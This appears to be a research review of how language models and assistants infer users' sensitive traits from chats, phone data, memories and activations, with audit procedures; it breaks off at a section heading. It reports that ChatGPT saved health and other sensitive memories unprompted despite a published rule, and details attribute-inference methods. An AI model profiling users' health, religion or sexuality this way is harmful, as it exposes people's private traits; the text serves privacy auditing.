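Language models can read calendars and photographs as easily as chats. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that imitates what an advertising company might do with ordinary phone permissions. It asked for access to contacts, current location, photos, calendar and, on iPhones, reminders. It uploaded only ten photos per person, prioritising screenshots, favourites and photos in folders with names like "private". Two Llama models drafted inferences from this data, and a further step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right.

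About a quarter of the inferences concerned location and 17% concerned money. Medical conditions made up 8.5%, religion 4.5%, mental health 2.6%, politics 2.4% and sexual orientation 1.4%.

The 465 American participants rated the five inferences about themselves. They rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Participants complained most often about wrong inferences about income. The models tended to infer, for instance, that someone living in a rich area was rich.

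Asking the person is a much more direct check than asking a researcher to read their comments, but people can rate only what the app told them, so the study can't show how many traits the app missed. Nearly a quarter of the inferences were also easier to get right because they were about "you or someone close to you". Many weren't really inferences. For example, the app identified one participant's ADHD from a calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta, an ADHD drug.

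Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about age and gender. The comparison doesn't tell us much, because the brokers were tested on fixed attributes, while the app's claims were not fixed in advance. A better control would mix in a few inferences made from a stranger's phone and count how many of these inferences participants also rated as accurate.

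### Choices in designing an audit

An auditor has to decide what to remove from the text before the model reads it. Staab and colleagues tested the effect of removing personal details by running the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial anonymiser, which took out places, ages, organisations, dates and the like. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the labels that human readers had found easiest, which were mostly traits people had stated outright. It fell only from 69% to 62% on the hardest labels, though there were very few of those.

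Redaction therefore removes much of what people state about themselves but little of what a reader can infer. Whether to test on raw or redacted text depends on who the attacker is. An assistant's operator sees the raw text, while an outside researcher may receive logs with the names removed. Testing on both shows roughly how much of the score comes from plain statements. (Rewriting text to hide a trait is a separate matter, because it is a defence.) Filters also miss some statements, so it helps to read a sample of the messages that got through, starting with those the model cites in its reasoning.

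Zaman and Garimella also tested how the amount of history affected the predictions, repeating each one with the first 5% of each user's messages, then 10%, and so on up to the whole history. With 5%, the F1 score was already 0.71 for gender and 0.70 for country, compared with 0.76 and 0.86 for the whole history. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes the same donated histories and gives a median of 427 messages per user, so for half the users, 5% is about 21 messages or fewer.

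The early result for country is less impressive when measured by accuracy, which was 59% compared with a final 81%. The two measures differ because a wrong answer such as "United States" lowers a country's recall but doesn't lower the precision of any of the four countries in the study. The article also reports that the model needed only 5% of the median user's history to reach a stable, correct answer on gender or country. That median excludes users for whom the model never settled on the right answer, so it doesn't mean that half of all users are exposed that quickly.

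More text doesn't always improve accuracy. The model classified 94% of Brazilians correctly from a quarter of their conversation history, but 81% from all of it. An auditor who tests only full histories would miss this. It is also better to measure the amount of text in messages than as a percentage of each user's history, since 5% of a heavy user's history can be longer than a light user's entire history.

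Real user histories are sensitive and hard to share. Staab's team kept their Reddit data private and released 525 synthetic examples instead. With synthetic users, the auditor also knows every trait because they wrote the profile. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from an American health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a chat about their troubles, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes.

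The model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Those rates cover only the 43% of attributes that it found evidence for, so it recovered about a third of each profile on its first guess. The three-guess rate is also meaningless for one attribute, a distress score with three levels, because three different guesses will always include the right one.

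The larger problem is that simulated users don't reveal the same things as real ones. Claude was prompted to treat personal information as private, yet 97.5% of its simulated chats revealed something about mental health conditions, compared with 57.5% of real counselling transcripts. Only 25% revealed the person's sex, compared with 86% of the real transcripts. The average number of attributes revealed was almost identical, at 9.0 and 9.1, so checking only the total would have missed these differences. I'd use simulated users to debug an audit, and real ones for any figure the audit reports.

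### Evidence or stereotype

A model can guess that a user is a man because he mentions his beard or because he asks about Linux. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of a model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring shortcuts. The model treated technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and current interests as a sign of youth.

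The mistakes fit this account. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It also placed 124 people in countries outside the study, 113 of them in the United States or Britain.

A model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its answer. When evidence is weak, a good guesser will favour the larger group, so some women would be misclassified even without a stereotype. But the model favoured men more than that would justify, classifying about 75% of users as men when 66% were. The guess of "United States" is harder to attribute to a stereotype. It may be a reasonable answer for a fluent English speaker who writes software among ChatGPT's users as a whole, but it failed here because the study recruited nobody who lived there.

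A correct answer also does not prove that the model had evidence about the person. The phone app inferred that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area did, and the participant confirmed it. The app would presumably have made the same inference about a neighbour of another faith.

The wording of the prompt affects what an audit measures. Staab's prompt, which *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts, always asks for three guesses. Zaman and Garimella allow only "Male" or "Female" for gender. A prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) instead lets the model answer "Unknown", asks for concrete clues and tells it not to guess from stereotypes. Both kinds of prompt are worth running, because a forced guess shows what an advertiser's system might assume about someone, while the stricter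 prompt comes closer to showing what the text supports.

Telling the model not to stereotype may not work, though. A more reliable check is to replace the suspicious detail, such as the Linux question, with a neutral one and see whether the answer changes. Testers should also report error rates for each group, because the overall score of 0.76 doesn't show that the model recognised only half the women.

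### Health, religion, politics and sexuality

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) has the best ground truth for health. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had filled in the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms. About a quarter scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms. They had more conversations about mental health (5.7% of the total, compared with 3.1% among the other participants) and more conversations late at night.

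The differences were too small to identify which individuals had symptoms. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.59. At its default threshold, it found 49% of the people with symptoms, and 34% of the roughly 280 people it flagged had them. It used only counts of different kinds of words, not the subjects or times of the conversations. A language model reading the whole history might do better, but the study didn't test that.

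This is far from the result in the simulated chats, where GPT-5.4 was right about mental health conditions 95% of the time. The tasks differ, since the simulated chats were all about the person's troubles, but the contrast is a good reason not to apply the 95% figure to real users. There is little evidence on other illnesses. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to search 179,057 of the donated conversations, and it found personal health information in 21% of them. Their survey had no questions about health, so nobody can check which of these users had the conditions they discussed.

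The 212 Indian participants reported their own religion, which makes the labels good, but the article gives no baseline for inferring it. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the sample had the same mix, answering "Hindu" for everybody would score 0.71, the same as the model scored on ChatGPT histories. The model scored 0.83 on YouTube searches, which do seem to reveal religion, unsurprisingly, since people search there for prayers and rituals.

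Results from India may not carry over to other countries. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the people they describe Christian or unaffiliated, and rarely Hindu, Jewish or Muslim. A model with this bias could score well on a mostly Christian group while misclassifying nearly everyone else in it, so an audit should report recall for each religion.

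The most convincing results are for politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 3,511 members of the website Debate.org, split almost equally between self-described Republicans and Democrats. The model read each member's arguments one at a time, guessed the member's party from each and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took a majority vote among each member's highest-confidence guesses.

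This gave a macro F1 of 0.69 on arguments outside the site's politics category, compared with 0.50 for blind guessing. Arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as those about politics (0.74 and 0.75), while those about sport, music and films revealed less. The score was higher on Reddit, at 0.80, but Lee and colleagues had inferred the Reddit users' labels from their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum, which selects committed partisans. Neither group included people without a party, who would be harder to classify.

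In the Indian sample, the model had to choose between the ruling party, the main opposition and another party. It scored 0.52 from ChatGPT histories and 0.29 from YouTube viewing. Guessing in proportion to each party's share of the sample would score at least 0.33, and more if one party dominates, so the YouTube result is worse than guessing. The article doesn't give the parties' shares, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing the 0.52 is.

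The evidence is weakest for sexual orientation. In the simulated chats, GPT-5.4 inferred orientation in 43 of 240 cases and was right in 93% of them, but always answering "straight" might do about as well, since most adults in a national survey are straight. The phone app made 32 inferences about orientation, one of them because a participant's contacts included Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. The app's accuracy figures combine these with inferences about every other subject. The survey behind the donated histories included no question about orientation. None of these studies compares inferences from real conversations with what users say about their own sexuality, so they provide no error rate for such inferences.

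## Checking what an assistant records about its user

A model may be able to infer a user's religion from their chats but never have done so. Users can more easily check what an assistant has recorded about them, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all show them at least some of it.

### How facts get into memory

ChatGPT has stored facts about its users in two main ways. The older one, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, is a list of *saved memories*, short notes such as "User is vegetarian". The model writes them during a conversation when the user asks it to remember something or when a detail seems likely to be useful later. It can read the notes in later chats.

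The newer way relies on a background process that OpenAI introduced in April 2025 and calls "dreaming". The process condenses many past chats into a summary and keeps it up to date. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as a past one when the trip ends. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving users to a version built on these summaries, though some can switch back to the list.

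ChatGPT can also search old chats directly, so a fact can resurface even if it is in neither the list nor the summary. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT more reliable at finding specific details in old chats for users on the paid Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* gives the example of a chilli sauce recipe from a year earlier. ChatGPT now also links to any past chat it used.

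Claude saves notes during the chat and files them by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An earlier version summarised conversations once a day. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats. Gemini keeps facts that users type into its settings or ask it to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It can also draw on connected Google apps such as Gmail, so it may have information the user never mentioned in a chat.

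### Rules on sensitive topics

Anthropic has the clearest rule. By default, Claude does not store anything about a user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or "similar areas". Users can turn this storage on. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy that Claude should consider when suggesting recipes. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information, and removes all of it if the user turns the setting off. It won't store government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

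OpenAI's published rule on remembering sensitive information has become weaker. When it announced memory in February 2024, OpenAI said it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Its help pages still said much the same in January 2026, when Dash, Wu and colleagues consulted them for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). The current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, omits that promise and only warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The new wording doesn't prove that ChatGPT now saves more sensitive information.

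Google has promised that Gemini will avoid "making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health" but will discuss such data if the user asks, 9to5Google reports. As worded, this restricts guessing but not storage, so it would not rule out storing a diagnosis that the user has typed in.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash and colleagues compared OpenAI's rule with real records. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, a third of them in the United States and most of the rest in Europe. The participants used their right of access under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to obtain their chat histories, which they donated to the researchers. Each saved memory appears in these files as a call to a tool named "bio". The researchers searched for those calls and found 2,050 entries from 65 people, along with the message that had triggered each one.

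Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues say ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. Matching phrases is a crude test, since it would count "I can't remember" as a request and miss "keep this in mind". The listed phrases are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. But even if the true number of requests were five times as high, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the entries without being asked.

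GPT-4o then compared every entry with the GDPR's definitions of personal data and special category data:

| Type of information | Share of entries | Share of the 65 people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health information | about 4% | 35% |

The 28% is best read as the share of entries that contain details such as a name or a job. The legal definition of personal data is broader and covers almost anything stored about an identifiable user.

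The 7% amounts to about 144 entries. Even if all 84 requests had concerned special category data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these entries without being asked. If GPT-4o's labels are right, this conflicts with the rule OpenAI was still publishing in January 2026.

Those labels are fairly unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. If 7% of entries contain special category data, always answering "no" would be right 93% of the time. (The 74% combines both legal categories, so agreement on special category data alone may have been better.)

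Labelling errors matter even more for the last column of the table, because one wrong flag is enough to count a person. The 65 people had about 32 entries each on average. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless entries. The probability that someone with 32 harmless entries would get at least one flag is

$$1-0.98^{32}\approx 0.48$$

GPT-4o may also have missed some sensitive entries, so the true share of people could be above or below 54%. Some entries are clearly sensitive, such as one in Italian that records that the user has rheumatoid arthritis.

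In its memory entries, ChatGPT mostly records what users said rather than inferring things about them. Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in an entry also appear in the user's history. They report this as 84% of entries being grounded in what users said, but the history includes earlier memories, which ChatGPT wrote itself. When they compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%.

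In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read each entry alongside the same history and rated how well the history supported it. It judged that 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased something in the history, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some entries with no apparent support came from uploaded files that GPT-4o hadn't seen, so somewhat under a quarter of the entries went beyond what the user had said. The ratings cover all entries together, so they don't show how many of the health entries ChatGPT had inferred.

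Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of entries. Their definition includes any wish or preference, so it covers an entry about wanting to get fit as well as a much more revealing one about a user's fear of failure.

### A larger collection of memories

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella, 2026) analysed 12,112 memories from 766 people in Brazil, India, Pakistan and elsewhere. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

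Garimella doesn't give an overall share for special category data, so the 7% can't be checked directly. The nearest figure is 0.7%, for "highly sensitive" entries about matters such as addiction, domestic violence or a mental health crisis. That category is much narrower, since it would exclude an ordinary mention of religion or an allergy. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and Garimella spot-checked the results but didn't measure agreement with human annotators. The analysis took a few hours, so the percentages are rough.

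The individual entries are more convincing. One lists six drugs, most with doses. Several are antipsychotics, so anyone who looks them up can infer that the user probably has a psychiatric condition, even though the entry names no illness. In this case ChatGPT recorded only what it had been told, but the entry still reveals something the user may not have stated.

Memories also describe people who never used the account. Garimella found identifying details about someone else in 703 entries, belonging to 205 users. These included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners.

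### Asking what the whole history could reveal

Most messages never lead to a saved memory, and even in the conversations Dash and colleagues studied that did produce entries, only about 9% of messages triggered one. While building a tool that rewrites revealing prompts, they trained other models to imitate how ChatGPT saves memories and applied them to the remaining messages as well. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

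A second kind of check therefore tests what a model could conclude from a user's whole exported history. Monteiro and colleagues ran a system that does this on 18 people's ChatGPT exports, and it linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. The participants browsed the results for about 15 minutes and then rated about 12 conclusions each, 215 in all.

The 18 participants were more interested than upset, averaging 4.33 and 1.67 respectively on a five-point scale. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Even so, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion about themselves.

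Participants were uncomfortable with 22 conclusions they considered wrong, but also with 15 they considered right, including one about legal records and a participant's gender identity. Comfort averaged 1.74 out of 5 for conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. Several people objected when the system treated a class assignment or a brainstorming session as evidence about them.

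Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the conclusions and why. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company would use them to improve its conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use them to target adverts, and 2.34 when outside tools would use them to act on the user's behalf. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the results don't show whether participants objected to advertisers or to the use of the conclusions for advertising.

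That distinction matters for ChatGPT, which began testing adverts in February 2026 on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI says that it can use past chats and memories to choose adverts if the user has personalised adverts switched on, but that advertisers never see the chats. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about an arrangement like this, in which the AI company does the targeting itself.

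All 18 participants lived in the United States and most knew a lot about AI, so other users may be less relaxed. They were also reacting to conclusions from a research system, and ChatGPT may never have drawn the same ones.

### A procedure for users and auditors

A user can do the first four steps below alone. An auditor needs the user's consent for all of them.

1. **Copy what the assistant displays.** The place to look is Settings > Personalization > Memory in ChatGPT, Settings > Memory in Claude, and "Personal context" under Settings & help in Gemini. It is also worth asking the assistant what it remembers, though its answer may contain mistakes.
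2. **Export the chat history and search it for memories.** Claude's exports include them. In ChatGPT's, the "bio" calls show notes that the model wrote during a chat, but they may not include summaries written in the background.
3. **Trace each memory to its source.** Mark whether the user stated it, whether the assistant inferred it, and whether it concerns the user at all. Then read the memories together, since several harmless ones can identify a person or suggest an illness.
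4. **Have a model draw conclusions from the user's messages.** It should cite the messages behind each conclusion and be free to answer "unknown". A model running on one's own computer is best, because uploading the history gives another company a copy.
5. **Ask the user to mark each conclusion right or wrong.** Include a few from a stranger's history as a control.

An auditor can test a provider's rule more directly by opening a new account, mentioning an invented illness in passing without asking the assistant to remember it, and then checking the memory page. With Claude's default settings, nothing about the illness should appear there. Garimella asks whether such rules work equally well in every language, so the test is worth repeating in several.

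Users often have to delete a piece of information in more than one place. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind a memory that came from it. Deleting only the memory leaves the chat, which ChatGPT may still search. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces mentions of a fact without deleting its source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. For information Gemini got from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app.

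An empty memory page doesn't prove that the assistant has no profile of the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Google was preparing a similar overview for Gemini in June 2026, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026). A model-written overview can also leave things out.

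Companies also build profiles for purposes other than memory. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used signals such as the times of day users are active to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18. Users can check whether the safeguards for teenagers apply to them, but this doesn't show them the evidence behind the prediction. An assistant may also infer a trait while composing an answer and never save it. No export would contain that inference, though it might be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

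## Looking for a profile of the user inside the model

Even a model with no saved memory can use the current conversation. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro, although the user never said where they live. Something it computed from the first message affected its answer to the second.

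Language models probably form a rough profile of the user, because they learn by predicting text, and information about the writer makes the next words easier to predict. Later training rewards answers that people like, which also favours tailoring answers to the user. The model recomputes any such profile from the conversation each time it replies, so researchers have to look for it in the activations. Outsiders can't access the activations of closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so researchers mostly study models with public weights.

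### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, processes each token (a word or part of a word) through 24 layers and represents it at each layer as a list of 2,880 numbers. A researcher runs the model on conversations with users whose trait is known, records the list $h$ for the last token at one layer, and fits a logistic regression to predict the trait from $h$, as in the Facebook Likes study. The probe gives each conversation a score, $w\cdot h+b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$ and $b$ is a constant. Its accuracy on conversations left out of training shows how easily a classifier can read the trait from that layer.

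A trait can be readable without affecting what the model writes. Researchers therefore also try *steering*, which means changing the activations while the model is answering. They add a multiple of the probe's weights,

$$h' = h + Nw$$

and compare the new answer with the old one. The change raises the probe's own score by $N\lVert w\rVert^2$ whatever the model does with it, so only a change in the answers counts as evidence.

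### The first full demonstration

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) carried out both steps on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced about 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. They then added a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and read the activations at that point. The probes identified the four traits with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98.

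The added sentence prompts the model to guess, so these probes may detect an estimate that the model wouldn't otherwise have made. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. These scored 0.91 to 0.96, and the team used this set for steering.

In one steering test, the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, and the model said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. A user's income may be a reason to suggest a cheaper route, but it doesn't affect which routes exist.

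The team tested 30 questions for each trait, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a follow-up poster, *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), they report that, across 120 requests, steering had the same effects as stating the trait in the prompt. As they gradually raised the user's status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

### Counting words works just as well

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of the probes' accuracy depends on the language model. Garg trained a classifier on the same simulated conversations, using only how often words, word pairs and short strings of letters appeared. The table gives the accuracies. For the fourth column, Garg trained the word classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations generated by LLaMa2Chat.

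| Trait | Probe | Word classifier | Word classifier, new source | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The word classifier does as well as the probe on every trait, to within the margin of error, and slightly better than all of the probes used for steering. Using only the user's messages gives nearly the same scores, so the clues are in what the simulated users wrote. This is unsurprising, because the conversations were meant to reveal the trait.

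The probes' accuracy therefore can't show that LLaMa2Chat has a profile of its user or, as Garg points out, that it lacks one. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text and the model's general knowledge together provide. A probe is informative when it is more accurate than a simple classifier trained on the same text, and here the word classifier left room for an improvement of only 2 to 8 percentage points.

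Other probes have outperformed word counts. One in *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts, on prompts from a different source than its training data. That probe detected whether a prompt presented someone's demographics as relevant to a decision, rather than detecting a trait of the user.

Testing a probe on different clues from those it was trained on is a good way to tell whether it does more than count words. Chen's team applied their gender probe to comments by real Reddit users and got 89.5% right without retraining it. This result is hard to compare with the word classifier's 0.76 on a new source, because the poster gives neither the share of men among those users nor a word classifier's score on the same comments.

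Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, made the test clues differ more from the training clues. They trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each prompt also described another person with different traits, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes had to learn which traits belonged to the user. They then tested the probes on users who gave only a name or an occupation.

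For Magistral, a French model, the probes predicted the usual gender of a first name with an AUC of 0.989, and whether a surname was more common among Black or white Americans with an AUC of 0.984. Across occupations, the gender readings in the three larger models had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job. A word classifier trained on "I'm a woman" could not link nursing to women, so that link must come from the language model. The results show that the model represents the gender it associates with a name or job along the same direction as a stated gender. However, the prompts were synthetic, and a particular user's gender may differ from the one typical of their job.

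### Does the steering result survive?

Steering changes the model's answer, though this shows less than it first seems to. The user's words are identical before and after steering, so they can't explain the change. Garg's analysis doesn't test steering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that steering along the race direction shifted a model's guess about the parents' country of origin between Nigeria and France.

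But steering only shows that changing a trait in the activations can change the model's answers, not that the model uses the trait when no one intervenes. To show that a profile shaped an ordinary answer, a researcher would have to find a difference between the answers two kinds of users get, remove the trait from the activations, and check whether the difference disappears.

The strength of the change also matters. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that as they increased $N$, answers referred more and more to the user's demographic group, until they were ill-formed and contained nothing else. A very strong change can therefore put a model into a state that no real conversation would produce.

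Accurately reading what a model assumes about its user doesn't guarantee control over the model's behaviour, either. Choi's team, at the research organisation Transluce, trained a language model to answer questions about a second model's activations, such as what gender the second model assumes the user to be. A version that read a single middle layer was often accurate, but using it to steer the second model barely changed that model's behaviour. Reliable steering required a version that read every layer.

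### When hobbies outweigh what the user said

The simulated users in Chen's study often revealed their traits through stereotypes, which makes it hard to tell what the model was responding to. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate stated traits from stereotypes. In each one, the user gives an introduction that may state a trait, then asks six times for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. These are either neutral, such as bread, or associated with a group, as miso soup is with Asian people.

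The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The probes were trained only on the introductions, with "no information" as one of the possible outputs. Because the training data included no labelled foods or hobbies, the probes couldn't simply have learned to associate miso soup with Asian users.

When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. On Llama the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But the association appeared in other responses. For example, when one such user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*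 (2026) also concludes that tests of a model's visible behaviour underestimate the demographic associations it encodes.

Stating a trait helped, but did not always outweigh stereotypes. When users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then mentioned things associated with another group, the probe on Gemma picked the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. These ranges also cover users of other races with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The probe on Llama was less affected by stereotypes, but still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

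These figures probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because few people mention six stereotypes in a row. The probes also became less reliable as conversations moved away from the introductions they were trained on. Even in neutral conversations, the age probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and Gemma's other readings became more random. The comparison with neutral conversations accounts for some of this, as does a second measure that doesn't use probes. The researchers checked which group the model gave the highest probability as the next word after "I think the race of this user is", and stereotypes shifted that too.

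Steering could correct the mistakes when the user had stated a trait. After the researchers steered each model towards the stated group, that group was the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations. For many groups, it was the most probable in every conversation.

The correction failed for users who had stated nothing. Steering towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in stories and recommendations. The probe had learned "no information" from introductions that left the trait out, and adding that pattern to the activations evidently does not remove a stereotype. This was the closest the study came to the removal test that would show whether a profile drives ordinary answers. The result does not support the idea that the profile sits in one direction that a developer can switch off.

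### Real conversations reveal much less

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the probing on real conversations with people who had reported their own traits. One dataset, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries and records their religion. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, contains 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States and records their political stance.

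The probes usually beat guessing in the later layers of the models, but not by much. The best macro F1 scores were about 0.40 across all categories, and about 0.70 when the probes chose between two equally common groups, where blind guessing scores 0.50. The probes did best on whether someone was a native English speaker, which people rarely keep secret.

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess PRISM users' traits from the text. It guessed religion correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for always giving the most common answer. It beat that baseline only for gender (58.6% compared with 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% compared with 58.9%).

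These results differ greatly from the near-perfect scores on simulated users, mainly because real people rarely give many clues about themselves in one conversation. Each test used only one conversation, so the results don't show that assistants can infer little about regular users. The ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied contained hundreds of messages per person. Most people in the Community Alignment Dataset also started from a set question, which hides what they would have chosen to talk about. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation predicted a model's later advice better than the user's traits did, so a model may treat groups differently without first inferring who belongs to them.

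An auditor also has to decide what counts as a correct reading. If an assistant treats a woman as a man, a probe that outputs "female" matches her real gender but not the way the assistant treats her. Choi and colleagues therefore compared their readings with the model's *revealed belief*, meaning the trait its answers imply. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write an obituary or a short biography of each PRISM user and noted the gender it used. Their trained reader matched this gender 73% of the time and the user's real gender 61% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the real gender 56% of the time. The 73% figure is more relevant to an audit of how an assistant treats people.

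Most of this research covers gender, age, race and class. Choi and colleagues tested religion, but only on synthetic prompts written to reveal it. None of these studies reports how well a probe detects illness or sexual orientation in real conversations.

### Profiles learned from a user's choices

A company can also build a profile into its system deliberately. Assistants often learn from a *reward model*, which scores possible answers according to how much people would like them. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores $r$ to predict their choices:

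$$P(\text{A chosen over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a single reward model assumes everybody has the same preferences. A *personalised reward model* makes the score depend on the user as well, written as $r(A,z_u)$. In a design that Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, $z_u$ is a vector that the system infers from a few of the user's past choices. It serves much the same purpose as a user embedding in a recommender.

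Such a vector could come to encode religion. Suppose, for example, that 30% of users are religious, and the system offers two answers to a question about grief, one of which suggests prayer. Religious users score that answer 2 points above the other and everyone else scores it 2 points below, so the two groups choose it 88% and 12% of the time. A single reward model can only predict the average, 35%, for every user. A personalised one predicts better by giving the two groups different vectors. By Bayes' rule, choosing the prayer answer once raises the probability that a user is religious from 30% to 76%, even if the user has never mentioned religion. A second such choice, if it is independent of the first within each group, raises it to 96%. Real preferences don't divide groups this clearly, so only a test can show how much a given system's vectors reveal.

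Nam and colleagues instead use a written summary of each user, which they say is easier for users to understand and control. A user could spot "is religious" in a summary, but not in a list of numbers. A summary can still imply things it doesn't state, as ChatGPT's list of one user's antipsychotic drugs did.

None of the probing studies above tested the vectors in personalised reward models. An auditor could test them the same way as recommender embeddings, by training a classifier on the vectors of users whose traits are known. PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset are both suitable, because participants chose between competing answers and also reported their religion (in PRISM) or political stance (in the Community Alignment Dataset). The Community Alignment Dataset's set questions make it a poor test of chat histories, but they help here. Many users started from the same question,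 so differences in their first choices can't come from having asked about different things.

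## Testing whether an assistant's answers use or expose a sensitive attribute

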